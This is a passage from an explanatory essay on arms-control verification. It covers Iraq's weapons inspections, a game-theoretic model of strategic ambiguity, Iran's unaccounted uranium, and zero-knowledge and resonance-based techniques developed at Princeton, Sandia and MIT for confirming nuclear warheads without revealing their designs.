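Iraq stopped cooperating later that year. The inspectors left in December 1998, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and UN weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. By then the Security Council had demanded a complete new declaration. Iraq submitted it in December, stating that it had no banned weapons, and George W. Bush and Tony Blair dismissed it. In February 2003 Blix assessed that there was no evidence of remaining weapons or significant programmes, as the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) notes. The invasion began in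 March.

The occupying powers then set up the Iraq Survey Group, with more than 1,200 staff, to find the weapons. *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*, by the group's head, Duelfer, describes its work from May 2003 to September 2004. The group could go anywhere, read captured files and question Iraq's former leaders in prison. Its report concludes, in the key findings of *Regime Strategic Intent*, that Iraq's WMD capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended. The group also found designs for three missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which had reached production.

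An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) called the December 2002 declaration the most accurate account of Iraq's programmes yet assembled. That may be too generous, but the declaration's central claim was true. Even so, the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the war, quotes Duelfer's view that there was still a small possibility of finding weapons. He held this view even though his group had far more access than any treaty would give inspectors.

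### Why Saddam left room for doubt

Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspectors even with no weapons to hide, but from the outside its behavior looked much like that of a state hiding them. Saddam feared assassination and didn't want foreigners in his palaces. His intelligence service believed the inspectors were spies. According to the Iraqi official who dealt with the inspectors, the government withheld the air force document partly because it feared Iran would sue over the chemical attacks.

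Saddam also had a reason to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had the weapons. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years, and he believed chemical weapons had stopped the Iranian army. Duelfer's inspectors found that he deliberately kept his capabilities ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, as RFE/RL reported. Many senior Iraqi officers were themselves unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had such weapons. Saddam worried that the inspections would expose Iraq's weakness, and he compared them to a blow on the wrist, which can disable a strong arm.

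This evidence has weaknesses. Much of it comes from prisoners who feared prosecution and had good reason to blame Saddam. His cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. Iraq also publicly denied having the weapons, and made its scientists sign statements, on pain of death, that they had kept no banned equipment or documents. It seems most likely that Saddam wanted to get sanctions lifted while keeping Iran afraid, but never found a way to do both.

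### A model of deterrence by doubt

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses Iraq to motivate a model in which refusing inspections can be rational and can even benefit the other side. In the model, A is a big power and B is a small one without advanced weapons. B can pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. B then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and A decides whether to attack.

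A gains *a* by attacking an unarmed B and *a − c* by attacking an armed one. If A leaves an armed B alone, A suffers an expected cost *d*, because the weapons might spread. This cost is higher if B is what the model calls "crazy", meaning that it might share its weapons with terrorists. Only A knows *a*, and only B knows whether it is crazy. There are three kinds of A:

- A **dove** has a negative *a* and never attacks.
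- An **opportunist** has an *a* between 0 and *c − d*, and attacks B only if B is unarmed.
- A **hawk** has an *a* above *c − d* and attacks in either case.

If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed B has to fear opportunists as well as hawks, so B will always try to get weapons if it can afford them. If there are never any inspections, an opportunist has to worry that B might be armed, which gives an unarmed B some protection and less reason to pay for a weapons programme. But B can't give up arming altogether, because an A that was certain that B was unarmed would have nothing to fear.

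In the model, an armed B doesn't show its weapons because A would take showing them as a sign that B is crazy, and might attack to get rid of the threat.

A numerical example shows how large the effect can be. Let *a* be equally likely to take any value from −5 to 5, and let *c* be 6. Leaving an armed B alone costs A 1 if B is normal and 10 if it is crazy, and one B in ten is crazy, so *d* is 1.9. Half of all weapons programmes succeed. An attack costs B 1.1, but having weapons reduces this to 0.1, and a programme costs B 0.225. Solving the model gives:

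| | Inspections always reveal the truth | No inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a normal B starts a programme | 100% | 31% |
| Chance that B ends up armed | 50% | 19% |
| Chance that A attacks | 30% | 45% |

Every kind of A is better off without inspections, because B is much less likely to be armed. A normal B is also slightly better off, since it usually saves the cost of the programme. But attacks are more common without inspections, so a result that both governments prefer isn't necessarily more peaceful.

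With different numbers in the model, some types of A do better with inspections. If weapons are so cheap that B would probably build them anyway, leaving A in doubt does little to stop B from arming, and some opportunists would rather know whether B is armed. Hawks and doves have no use for the information because it wouldn't change what they do. Baliga and Sjöström show that, under some conditions, certain opportunists therefore send a tough message demanding inspections, while hawks and doves send a conciliatory one to discourage B from arming.

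This is a form of the transparency–security trade-off, because A can't promise to leave B alone after learning that B is weak. Rivals who want to settle a dispute by simulation would have the same problem if they proved to each other what forces they had before agreeing to be bound by the result.

The model fits Iraq only partly. In the model, B can prove at any time that it is unarmed. Iraq could no longer do so by 2003, because it had destroyed the evidence and few governments trusted its word. B also has only one opponent, while Saddam had to deter Iran and reassure the United States. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country facing two adversaries, one inclined to attack if the country is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Whether ambiguity makes sense depends on how hawkish the two are and how good their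 intelligence is. American intelligence on Iraq was poor, with few sources inside the country, as PBS (2004) reported from Duelfer's findings, so the doubt Saddam meant for Tehran also affected decisions in Washington.

### Iran's missing uranium

Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already measured. In June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign.

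Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes the agency's confidential report of 13 November. In an earlier report, the IAEA said it had no information on the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). In the November report, the agency called the lack of information a "serious proliferation concern", as quoted in Shapiro's *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026).

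The agency is also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, but inspectors have so far learned little from the declaration beyond the plant's existence. Diplomats have told Reuters that they believe it is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors have never visited the plant or seen its design plans. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*, the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material.

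The agency has a good figure for Iran's uranium stock in June 2025, which opens the material balance, but no figures for what has happened since. Iran may have moved the uranium, enriched it further or left it under the rubble. Refusing access may help Iran deter another attack, or it may simply keep Israel and the United States from learning which sites to bomb next.

If inspectors do return and find only 300 kg, Iran could say that the bombing destroyed or scattered the rest. To check this, the inspectors would have to dig through collapsed tunnels and estimate how much uranium was there when the bombs fell. Even if Iran was telling the truth, they might end up with the same problem UNSCOM had with the weapons Iraq destroyed in 1991.

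## Princeton's zero-knowledge comparison of warheads

Inspectors can weigh and sample uranium, as the IAEA did in South Africa, without exposing a weapon design. But radiation measurements good enough to show that a sealed container holds a real warhead would also reveal something about the warhead's shape and materials, which could help a rival model the weapon or another country build one. Partly for this reason, American and Russian inspectors have counted missiles and re-entry vehicles without examining the warheads inside. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

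Since 2012, Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton University and the cryptographer Boaz Barak have been working on a test that would show an inspector whether two warheads match without producing a measurement of either. The test can't detect warheads that the host keeps hidden. In a 2015 talk at Los Alamos, Glaser and Goldston called this problem very important but left it aside.

### Why neither side trusts the electronics

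The test is meant to replace the information barrier, a device that shows only pass or fail. Glaser and colleagues describe two versions. One, the attribute test, checks for agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on such a test between 1996 and 2002. Its weakness is that the host knows the thresholds. If the device checks for at least 2 kg of plutonium, a host with a 4 kg warhead component can hand over half the plutonium and keep the rest.

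A template test compares the item's whole radiation signature with that of a reference item. Such a test is harder to fool, but the stored signature may be as secret as the design.

With either version, each side fears that the other has rigged the device. In arms control, certification is the host's check that the device can't leak secrets, and authentication is the inspector's check that its results are genuine. The device will probably stay with the host between inspections, which gives the host time to add a hidden circuit that makes it report a pass on command. If the inspector built the device, a hidden circuit could store the warhead's signature for the inspector to collect later.

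Opening the box is not enough to verify the electronics inside. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a modern chip may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Nobody can currently confirm that such a chip contains only the declared circuits.

One precaution is for the inspector to supply n copies of the device and let the host take apart all but two. If cheating requires both remaining copies to be rigged, the inspector's chance of cheating undetected is at most 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 percent for ten copies. But one rigged copy might be enough to leak a secret, and with ten copies it has a 20 percent chance of being one of the two left intact. The precaution also fails if the host can't recognise a rigged chip after taking it apart.

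Some researchers have therefore turned to 1980s computers, which have larger components. Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier from about 500 analog parts that either side can examine one by one. The Princeton group instead tried to avoid collecting secret data at all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wrote in *Nature* in 2014 that "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden".

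### Detectors that start partly full

The Princeton test is a physical version of the marble game, with neutrons as the marbles. A generator fires neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (14 MeV) at the item. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so an array of detectors behind the item would normally record a shadow image, like an X-ray.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but hasn't boiled. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble that stays in place. A tube can therefore keep a running total over several exposures without electronics. Technicians clear it by applying pressure, which turns the bubbles back into droplets.

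The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. The inspector chooses a reference item, for example by picking a warhead from a deployed missile. The host puts it and the items to be tested in sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on N, the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector chooses how to orient the items.
4. Out of the inspector's sight, the host exposes the detectors to neutrons until each holds N minus the number of bubbles it should gain behind a genuine warhead. This preload is the complement, or photographic negative, of the warhead's neutron image.
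5. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item. Opaque covers hide the preloads.
6. The host exposes the items to the beam, while each side monitors the neutron output with its own instrument.
7. The two sides count the bubbles. An item passes if its counts differ from N by no more than chance would explain.

Suppose N is 1,000, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles in the detector behind its core and 650 in the one near its edge. The host preloads those detectors with 600 and 350 bubbles. After the exposure both hold about 1,000, the number the beam would produce with nothing in its path. If the item is a spoof (a fake presented as genuine) with a less dense core, the first detector might gain 550 bubbles and end up with 1,150.

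The host could hide this by preloading that detector with 450 instead of 600. But the host doesn't know which item the inspector will pair with which set, and the altered set would give the wrong total if the inspector placed it behind the reference item.

In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston simulated the test on a ball of concentric shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. In the spoof, lead rings replaced the tungsten ones, which weighed 7.75 kg in total. With N at 1,000 and a threshold that 5 percent of honest items would fail by chance, the readings of 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the spoof more than 99 percent of the time. This was an easy case, because replacing all the tungsten is a fairly crude deception.

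### Why the noise reveals nothing

The average counts are flat, but an inspector could also measure how much the counts vary. Very few of the neutrons crossing a detector make a bubble, and each one does so independently of the others, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so a count that averages 400 has a standard deviation of √400, or 20.

If the host preloaded a detector with exactly 600 bubbles every time and the exposure added 400 on average, the total would average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 20, because only the number of added bubbles would vary. The detector near the edge, with exactly 350 preloaded and 650 added on average, would also average 1,000, but with a standard deviation of 25.5. By repeating the test and comparing the scatter, an inspector could recover the image that the preloads were supposed to hide.

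The solution is to make the preload random too. If the host makes it with neutrons, it is itself a Poisson count with mean a = N − x, where x is the average number of bubbles added behind the item. The exposure adds an independent Poisson count with mean b = x. The probability that the total is k is then

Σⱼ [e^(−a) aʲ / j!] · [e^(−b) b^(k−j) / (k−j)!] = e^(−(a+b)) (a+b)ᵏ / k!

The right-hand side is a Poisson distribution with mean a + b, which equals N, so neither the average nor the scatter depends on the secret x. The count in every detector behind a genuine item has a standard deviation of about 32.

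This argument holds only if the inspector can't tell old bubbles from new ones and the detectors are equally sensitive during both exposures. The host must also measure its warheads accurately beforehand. If it bases every preload on the same noisy image, the same small errors will recur at every inspection, and an inspector could find them by averaging over many items.

The test leaks secrets when an item doesn't match. If a detector would gain y bubbles behind the spoof, its total averages N − x + y, so an inspector who knows y can work out x. The worst case for the host is an empty container thin enough to let nearly all the neutrons through. Then y is about N, the total is about 2N − x, and the counts reveal the complete image of the genuine warhead.

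### The odds for a cheating host

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) calculates how often a dishonest host could cheat without being caught. Suppose the host supplies n sets of detectors for n items, including the reference item. Let q (β in the paper) be the highest probability that an item tested with the wrong set passes by chance.

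If the host presents s spoofs but preloads a different number of sets for spoofs, at least one item must get the wrong set. The host then escapes with probability at most q. It does better by preparing exactly s spoof sets, because the inspector might happen to assign them all correctly. There are C(n, s) ways to choose which s items get the spoof sets, and only one is right. The chance of escaping is therefore at most

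1/C(n, s) + q(1 − 1/C(n, s))

At least one item is genuine, so s can be anything from 1 to n − 1. C(n, s) is smallest at these two extremes, where it equals n. This gives the general bound

1/n + q(1 − 1/n)

With n = 10 and q = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. With only one item to compare against the reference item, the bound rises to 0.55.

By this formula, nine spoofs are no riskier for the host than one, but five would reduce its chance of escaping detection to about 10 percent. A host that has decided to cheat might as well replace every item except the reference item.

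The 19 percent figure probably overstates the host's chance of escaping detection. If the host has prepared equal numbers of spoofs and spoof sets, any wrong assignment creates at least two mismatches. If each mismatch passes independently with probability 0.1, the host's chance of escaping is about 11 percent. Repeating the test lowers it further. Even at 19 percent a round, the host would have less than a 1 percent chance of surviving three independent rounds with the same items.

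The host could also preload every set halfway between the genuine item and the spoof, so every item is off by only half the difference. This is harder to spot in one round, but Philippe and colleagues expect repeated testing to reveal it.

A more important assumption is that the inspector picks an orientation and neutron energy at which the spoof looks different from a real warhead. A missing piece that is obvious from the side might be almost invisible from the front. Philippe and colleagues assume that some revealing combination exists, but the inspector has to find it, and the host knows where the spoof is easiest to detect.

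An honest host risks false alarms. If each genuine item has a 5 percent chance of failing, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of ten will fail. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how many retests to allow before a failed test counts as a violation.

### Steel and aluminium cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the comparison at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using 2-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts. An aluminium hood hid the arrangement, as a container would in an inspection. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind it, about 110 cm from a source of 14 MeV neutrons.

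The researchers first took ten images of the reference arrangement to work out the preloads. They then tested an identical arrangement and four spoofs. Bubbles hide each other in photographs when a tube has too many, so the researchers used short exposures that gave about 120 bubbles per detector. They added up ten runs for an effective N of 1,191.

For each arrangement they calculated a statistic T, the sum of the squared deviations from N at the seven detectors, each divided by the variance expected for a genuine item. A genuine item should score about 7 on average. P is the probability that a genuine item would score at least as high as the one tested.

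| Arrangement under the hood | T | P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 0.474 |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two spoofs) | 133 and 88 | both below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 0.013 |

The first three spoofs had essentially no chance of passing. The last one would fail if the two sides had agreed to reject items with P below 0.05, but pass if they had chosen 0.01. Much of the noise came from calibrating the detectors and measuring the reference arrangement, and more exposures can improve both. The variance was about two and a half times the theoretical minimum. At the minimum, the aluminium substitution would probably have stood out clearly.

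The identical arrangement produced about as much scatter as expected, which is consistent with the inspector learning nothing. But data from seven detectors can't rule out a small leak of information that builds up over hundreds of inspections.

The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. The detectors always held the complement of the reference arrangement, so the experiment tested the comparison but not the random assignment that is supposed to deter cheating. Real warheads also have more complicated shapes, and a clever host would try subtler substitutions than replacing a whole cube.

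### Sandia's objections

In September 2014, before this experiment, Sandia National Laboratories brought together specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control to examine the proposal. Marleau and colleagues reported that the proposal combined two good ideas that could also be used separately. One is to let the inspector choose the pairings at the last minute, which builds confidence even if the host keeps control of the equipment. The other is to preload the detectors so that a genuine item gives a flat result.

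The reviewers' criticisms were mostly practical. A cryptographic protocol can quickly repeat its challenge thousands of times, but each neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. With two items, as in the marble game, it takes seven rounds to reach 99 percent confidence. The reviewers doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements per item.

They worried more about honest mistakes. If the item is slightly out of position, the image and its negative no longer line up, and the outlines of internal parts appear as pairs of high and low counts. A small misalignment could gradually leak the design while passing every test. Errors in the neutron dose have a similar effect. If the generator failed to switch on, the inspector would read the preloads alone.

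The same problem makes the equipment hard to check. Inspectors want to see it reject a known fake, because otherwise every container could be empty and every detector preloaded to the same level without their noticing. But rejecting a fake reveals part of the preload, and inspectors would learn most from a fake whose composition they knew. In the 2016 version of the protocol, they can instead have some used detectors cleared and exposed again, which shows that the detectors work without risking revealing the image.

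The reviewers suggested tipping all the detectors into a box before counting them, so that the inspector learns the counts but not where each one came from. Glaser, Barak and Goldston had made a similar suggestion in 2013. The inspector could still tell that two items differ, and roughly by how much, but not where.

In their 2015 talk, Glaser and Goldston proposed letting the host check the results before the inspector sees them. After the exposure, the two sides would photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped. The host would then examine the detectors in private and release them if the counts looked flat. The inspector could then compare them with the developed photographs. The film serves as a commitment, because the host can't alter the detectors without detection. In a second scheme, the host would examine only its own share of the detectors and then let the inspector read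 the rest.

Both schemes allow the host to suppress an embarrassing result, which the Sandia reviewers had warned would weaken the benefit of the inspector's random choice. If a spoof has an even chance of passing each round and the host may dismiss two failures as accidents, the spoof has an 87.5 percent chance of passing within three attempts. Counting every suppressed result as a failure would prevent this, but a host that had merely misaligned a genuine warhead would then have to choose between looking guilty and revealing secrets.

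The reviewers noted that a host might occasionally fail a test on purpose to keep others guessing, and recalled Saddam Hussein's ambiguity about his weapons.

### Finding one genuine warhead

"You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Confirming that may be the hardest part of the scheme, since the comparison alone can't rule out a set of identical dummies.

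The inspector could take the reference item from a deployed missile, since a state has little reason to put dummies on missiles it relies on, but a host that expected the inspection could have planted a few. The Sandia reviewers suggested that the inspector pick several warheads at random from a large missile force and compare them with each other. A mixture of dummies and real warheads would fail the comparison, and if 10 percent of the warheads were dummies, the chance of picking five dummies in a row would be about one in 100,000. To be reasonably safe from detection, the host would have to put dummies on most of its missiles, which would largely disarm it.

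That is a good argument for the United States or Russia, which almost certainly have thousands of working warheads. It is much weaker for a state or bargaining agent that may be bluffing about having any. If all its missiles carry identical dummies, an inspector who selects from them at random will find nothing wrong. The inspector would need other evidence, such as an attribute test showing that the reference item contains plutonium. Even then, matching neutron images wouldn't show that the warheads' electronics work or that their missiles can reach a target.

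A reference item must stay genuine after the inspector accepts it. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, points out that the item must be present at every later comparison, so the inspector needs an unbroken chain of custody for as long as the treaty lasts. The item is a nuclear weapon that belongs to the host and will probably sit in the host's storage. Each type of warhead needs its own reference item. If New START had relied on such items, American and Russian inspectors would have been unable to check the seals on them after inspections stopped in March 2020.

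The reviewers asked whether a protocol could compare today's items with the reference item as it was when the inspector first accepted it. Such a protocol would remove the need to guard the reference item for decades, but the reviewers didn't know whether one was possible.

### Tests with nuclear material

The cubes in the 2016 experiment stopped different numbers of neutrons, but two isotopes of uranium stop almost the same number. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Fissile Isotope Detection as a Complement to Zero Knowledge Neutron Radiography* that high-energy neutron images are not sensitive to the isotopes of uranium or plutonium. A host could therefore keep its highly enriched uranium and submit a copy made of depleted uranium, which is useless as a bomb's main explosive material.

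The Princeton group addresses this by adding a second measurement with slower neutrons, below 1 MeV. These readily split uranium-235 and plutonium-239 but rarely split uranium-238. Fission releases faster neutrons, so bubble detectors that respond only above 1 MeV should mostly register neutrons from fission.

For this the group built a neutron source called Excalibur, a generator inside a steel cylinder that slows the neutrons. Staff can switch it between fast and slow neutrons in less than an hour. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues found in *Characterizing the Experiment for Calibration with Uranium (Excalibur) Neutron Source* (2025) that 89 percent of the neutrons in the slow mode had energies below 0.8 MeV.

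In the 2024 tests, depleted uranium gave a stronger fission signal than steel, aluminium, lead or plastic. The group then compared one kind of uranium with another. *Optimizing a detection system for fissile material in nuclear disarmament verification* (2026) reports measurements, some made with bubble detectors, on blocks of depleted uranium and uranium enriched to 16 percent. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, which should be easier to tell from depleted uranium. Other groups have worked on isotope-sensitive tests that use neutron resonances. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (2026), for example, describes a portable system that its developers used on plutonium and uranium.

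The group has also been refining the images. Jeon, Gilson and colleagues achieved a resolution of a few millimetres by locating the bubbles along a tube (*Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification*, 2022). Jeon, Gilbert and colleagues replaced the single row of detectors with a four-by-four grid and tested it on a cube of 64 blocks (*Solving the Rubik's Cube*, 2023). Their first bubble counts agreed reasonably well with simulations.

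Sandia developed CONFIDANTE, a system that compares two items without a preload. The items sit on opposite sides of a neutron detector, which is surrounded by a rotating cylindrical mask. Wherever the mask has an opening on one side, it has solid plastic on the other. As it turns, it lets in neutrons from part of one item while blocking those from the same part of the other. If the items are identical, any drop in neutrons from one is offset by an equal rise from the other, so the count rate stays constant apart from random noise.

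*Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2018) describes a test of this with two hollow hemispheres of plutonium dioxide at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. With both facing the detector, the count over 25 hours was consistent with a constant rate (P = 0.17). When the researchers turned one hemisphere 90 degrees, 15 hours of data were enough to reject the match. An image reconstructed from 48 hours of data showed where each object had material the other lacked, so a failed comparison leaks information here too.

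CONFIDANTE stores no image, so it avoids the risk of exposing one. But it relies on the items' own neutron emissions. Plutonium emits enough neutrons, though the Livermore measurement was slow, at less than one count per second. Uranium emits far fewer, so the method would be hard to use on uranium components. The inspector also still needs to trust that one of the warheads is genuine.

The second version has a 3D-printed spherical mask. *Application of Fast-neutron Time-encoded Imaging for Warhead Verification* (Krentz-Wee, 2020) reports that it could tell neutron sources apart when their diameters differed by more than 5 cm, which is too coarse to catch many plausible spoofs. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest demonstration, in which the system sounds an alarm if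 the count falls outside agreed limits. The paper reports alarm rates "large enough to encourage treaty compliance" in twenty laboratory trials.

None of these tests used a real warhead. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* describes a mock inspection that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held in March 2023 at a former military site in Menzingen, Switzerland. Inspectors used radiation measurements to confirm that selected items were not nuclear. This is much easier than verifying a warhead, because an item that isn't a weapon has no warhead design to hide.

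## MIT's warhead test by nuclear resonance

A shadow image shows where an object is thick or dense, but it may not show which isotopes the object contains. Isotopes of one element have the same number of electrons and differ only in their number of neutrons. X-rays interact mainly with electrons, so they pass through two isotopes of plutonium in almost the same way. Fast neutrons do too. A host could therefore replace weapon-grade plutonium, which is more than 90 percent plutonium-239, with reactor-grade plutonium, which is about 60 percent plutonium-239 and easier to get.

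The Princeton group is adding a second measurement to catch such swaps. At MIT, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) built their whole test around isotopes, proposing it in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. The test relies on nuclear resonances, the energies at which a particular isotope strongly absorbs or scatters radiation. It catches a change of isotope much better than the Princeton test but protects secrets less completely, because the inspector gets a real measurement of the warhead, disguised by a foil whose composition only the host knows.

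### Gaps in a beam

In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a photon of exactly the right energy and then emits photons as it returns to its normal state. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) tested the MIT method in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. They used uranium-238, which has resonances at 2.176, 2.209 and 2.245 MeV, among others, whereas lead has none below 2.3 MeV.

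Each resonance is about 1 eV wide. A good germanium detector blurs it to about 1,000 eV, but an isotope's resonances are usually more than 10,000 eV apart, so most still appear as separate lines.

A beam with a continuous range of photon energies has narrow gaps at the resonant energies after it passes through uranium-238. More uranium makes the gaps deeper. A lead copy with the same mass per unit area weakens the beam about as much overall but leaves no gaps at those energies.

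### The encrypting foil

In the 2016 design, an accelerator fires electrons into a metal target, which emits the photons. They pass through the warhead, which sits in an opaque box, and then hit the encrypting foil. The foil contains some of the same isotopes as the warhead, in amounts that only the host knows. Its nuclei absorb some of the remaining resonant photons and emit new ones. Detectors off to the side count these new photons, and thick lead shields the detectors from the warhead's own radiation.

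The more plutonium-239 the warhead contains, the fewer photons reach the foil at that isotope's resonances, and the weaker the signal. The inspector measures the reference item and the tested item in the same orientation with the same foil and compares the two signals.

The detectors form no image. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) analyse this kind of measurement in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*. Leaving the foil aside, the reading is an average, over all the rays in the beam, of

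e^(−total absorption along the ray)

Very different objects can let through the same average share of photons. An object whose halves each let through 50 percent has the same average as one whose halves let through 90 percent and 10 percent, but the second object contains about 74 percent more absorbing material.

This helps keep the warhead's mass secret, but it also means a misshapen fake could pass at one orientation. The inspector therefore repeats the comparison at randomly chosen orientations. In simulations with a model of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements detected a set of standard fakes with more than 99.9 percent probability (Murphy 2016, *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting*). Kemp claimed that building a new weapon would be easier than building a fake that passed.

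### One signal, many warheads

Suppose 10,000 photons at a plutonium-239 resonance enter the reference warhead. It lets 40 percent of them through, and 5 percent of those that reach the foil lead to a count in the detectors:

10,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 200 counts

An identical warhead also gives about 200 counts. Two measurements of identical warheads typically differ by about √(200 + 200) = 20 counts. A fake without plutonium-239 might let 70 percent through and give 350 counts. The excess of 150 is more than six times the expected noise, so the fake fails the test.

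The inspector can't deduce the warhead's design from 200 counts. A warhead that lets through 20 percent, with a foil that returns 10 percent, gives the same signal as one that lets through 80 percent with a foil that returns 2.5 percent.

Equal signals support a match only if the foil stays the same. If the host could swap in a foil that returned 2.9 percent when presenting the fake, the fake would also give a signal of about 200. To prevent this, both sides can keep the foil in joint custody between measurements. The inspector can also use the lines in the spectrum to confirm which isotopes the foil contains, though not how much of each.

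The host must also prevent the inspector from measuring the foil with an empty box in front of it. The inspector would get 500 counts and could divide 200 by 500 to learn that the warhead lets through 40 percent. Measuring a fake would reveal similar information if the inspector learned what was in it. As in the Princeton test, a failed comparison can leak part of what the host wanted to hide.

### Uranium, lead and an hour per object

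Vavrek and colleagues had no warheads, so they put depleted uranium plates between slabs of plastic that stood in for explosives. In their fakes, they replaced some or all of the uranium with lead of nearly the same mass per unit area. The foil was 3.18 mm of depleted uranium followed by 63.5 mm of aluminium. Measuring each object took about an hour with three detectors.

The signal in the table is the total rate in six uranium-238 lines, in counts per microampere-hour of beam. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, and 3 would be a reasonable threshold for raising an alarm.

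| Item compared with the reference | Reference signal | Item signal | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin uranium, measured again the next day | 87.9 | 99.4 | 1.7 |
| Lead copy of the thin reference | 87.9 | 140.8 | 7.9 |
| Same lead copy, measured again | 87.9 | 153.4 | 9.8 |
| Lead copy of the thick reference | 59.0 | 109.9 | 10.7 |
| Thick reference with half the uranium replaced | 59.0 | 84.6 | 4.6 |

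All the fakes failed and the genuine item passed. Away from the resonances, the uranium and lead gave similar signals, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the swap.

The experiment used the same object as both the reference and the genuine item, so it didn't test whether two separately made warheads would match. Even so, the object's signal rose by 13 percent overnight, mostly because the beam had changed. If the statistical error had been half as large, this drift would have been a 3.5-sigma difference and set off a false alarm. Treaty inspections would need a steadier and stronger beam.

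Real warheads are also much thicker. The test objects had 11 and 17 grams of material per square centimetre along the beam, compared with about 50 to 200 in published warhead models. The useful resonance lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. By the paper's estimates, each measurement in the hardest plutonium case would have taken more than a year with the experiment's equipment.

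A dedicated facility with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors could reduce this to about five hours. Some uranium warheads would take 15 to 20 minutes per orientation. Vavrek and colleagues put the cost at around $5 million. But these times count only the periods when the detectors are ready to record. For one warhead model, they estimate that detectors like those in the experiment would be unable to record about 90 percent of the time at the higher current. More detectors and better filters would help.

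### The same idea with slow neutrons

Neutrons with energies of a few electronvolts also have resonances in uranium and plutonium, and they are easier to sort by energy. The source emits them in short pulses, and faster ones reach the detector sooner. Over a distance d, a neutron of mass m that arrives after time t has energy

E = m(d/t)²/2

A 1 eV neutron takes about 1.1 milliseconds to travel 15 metres, while a 10 eV neutron takes about 0.34 milliseconds. The detector can therefore record the gaps in the beam directly, without a fluorescing foil.

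Explosives stop most of these neutrons, so the method works best on the pit, the weapon's hollow plutonium core. *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) proposes that the host dismantle the reference warhead and the warhead being tested in a closed area where nobody can add or remove objects. The host puts the pits in marked boxes, and the inspectors use a Geiger counter to check that the other boxes contain no radioactive parts.

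In this version, the host hides the pit's shape with a mask that is thick where the pit is thin, and vice versa. Every neutron's path then crosses the same total thickness, so the image resembles that of a flat plate. The mask serves the same purpose as Princeton's preloaded detectors. In simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to tell weapon-grade from reactor-grade plutonium with 5-sigma confidence. A research reactor could supply that many in a fraction of a second.

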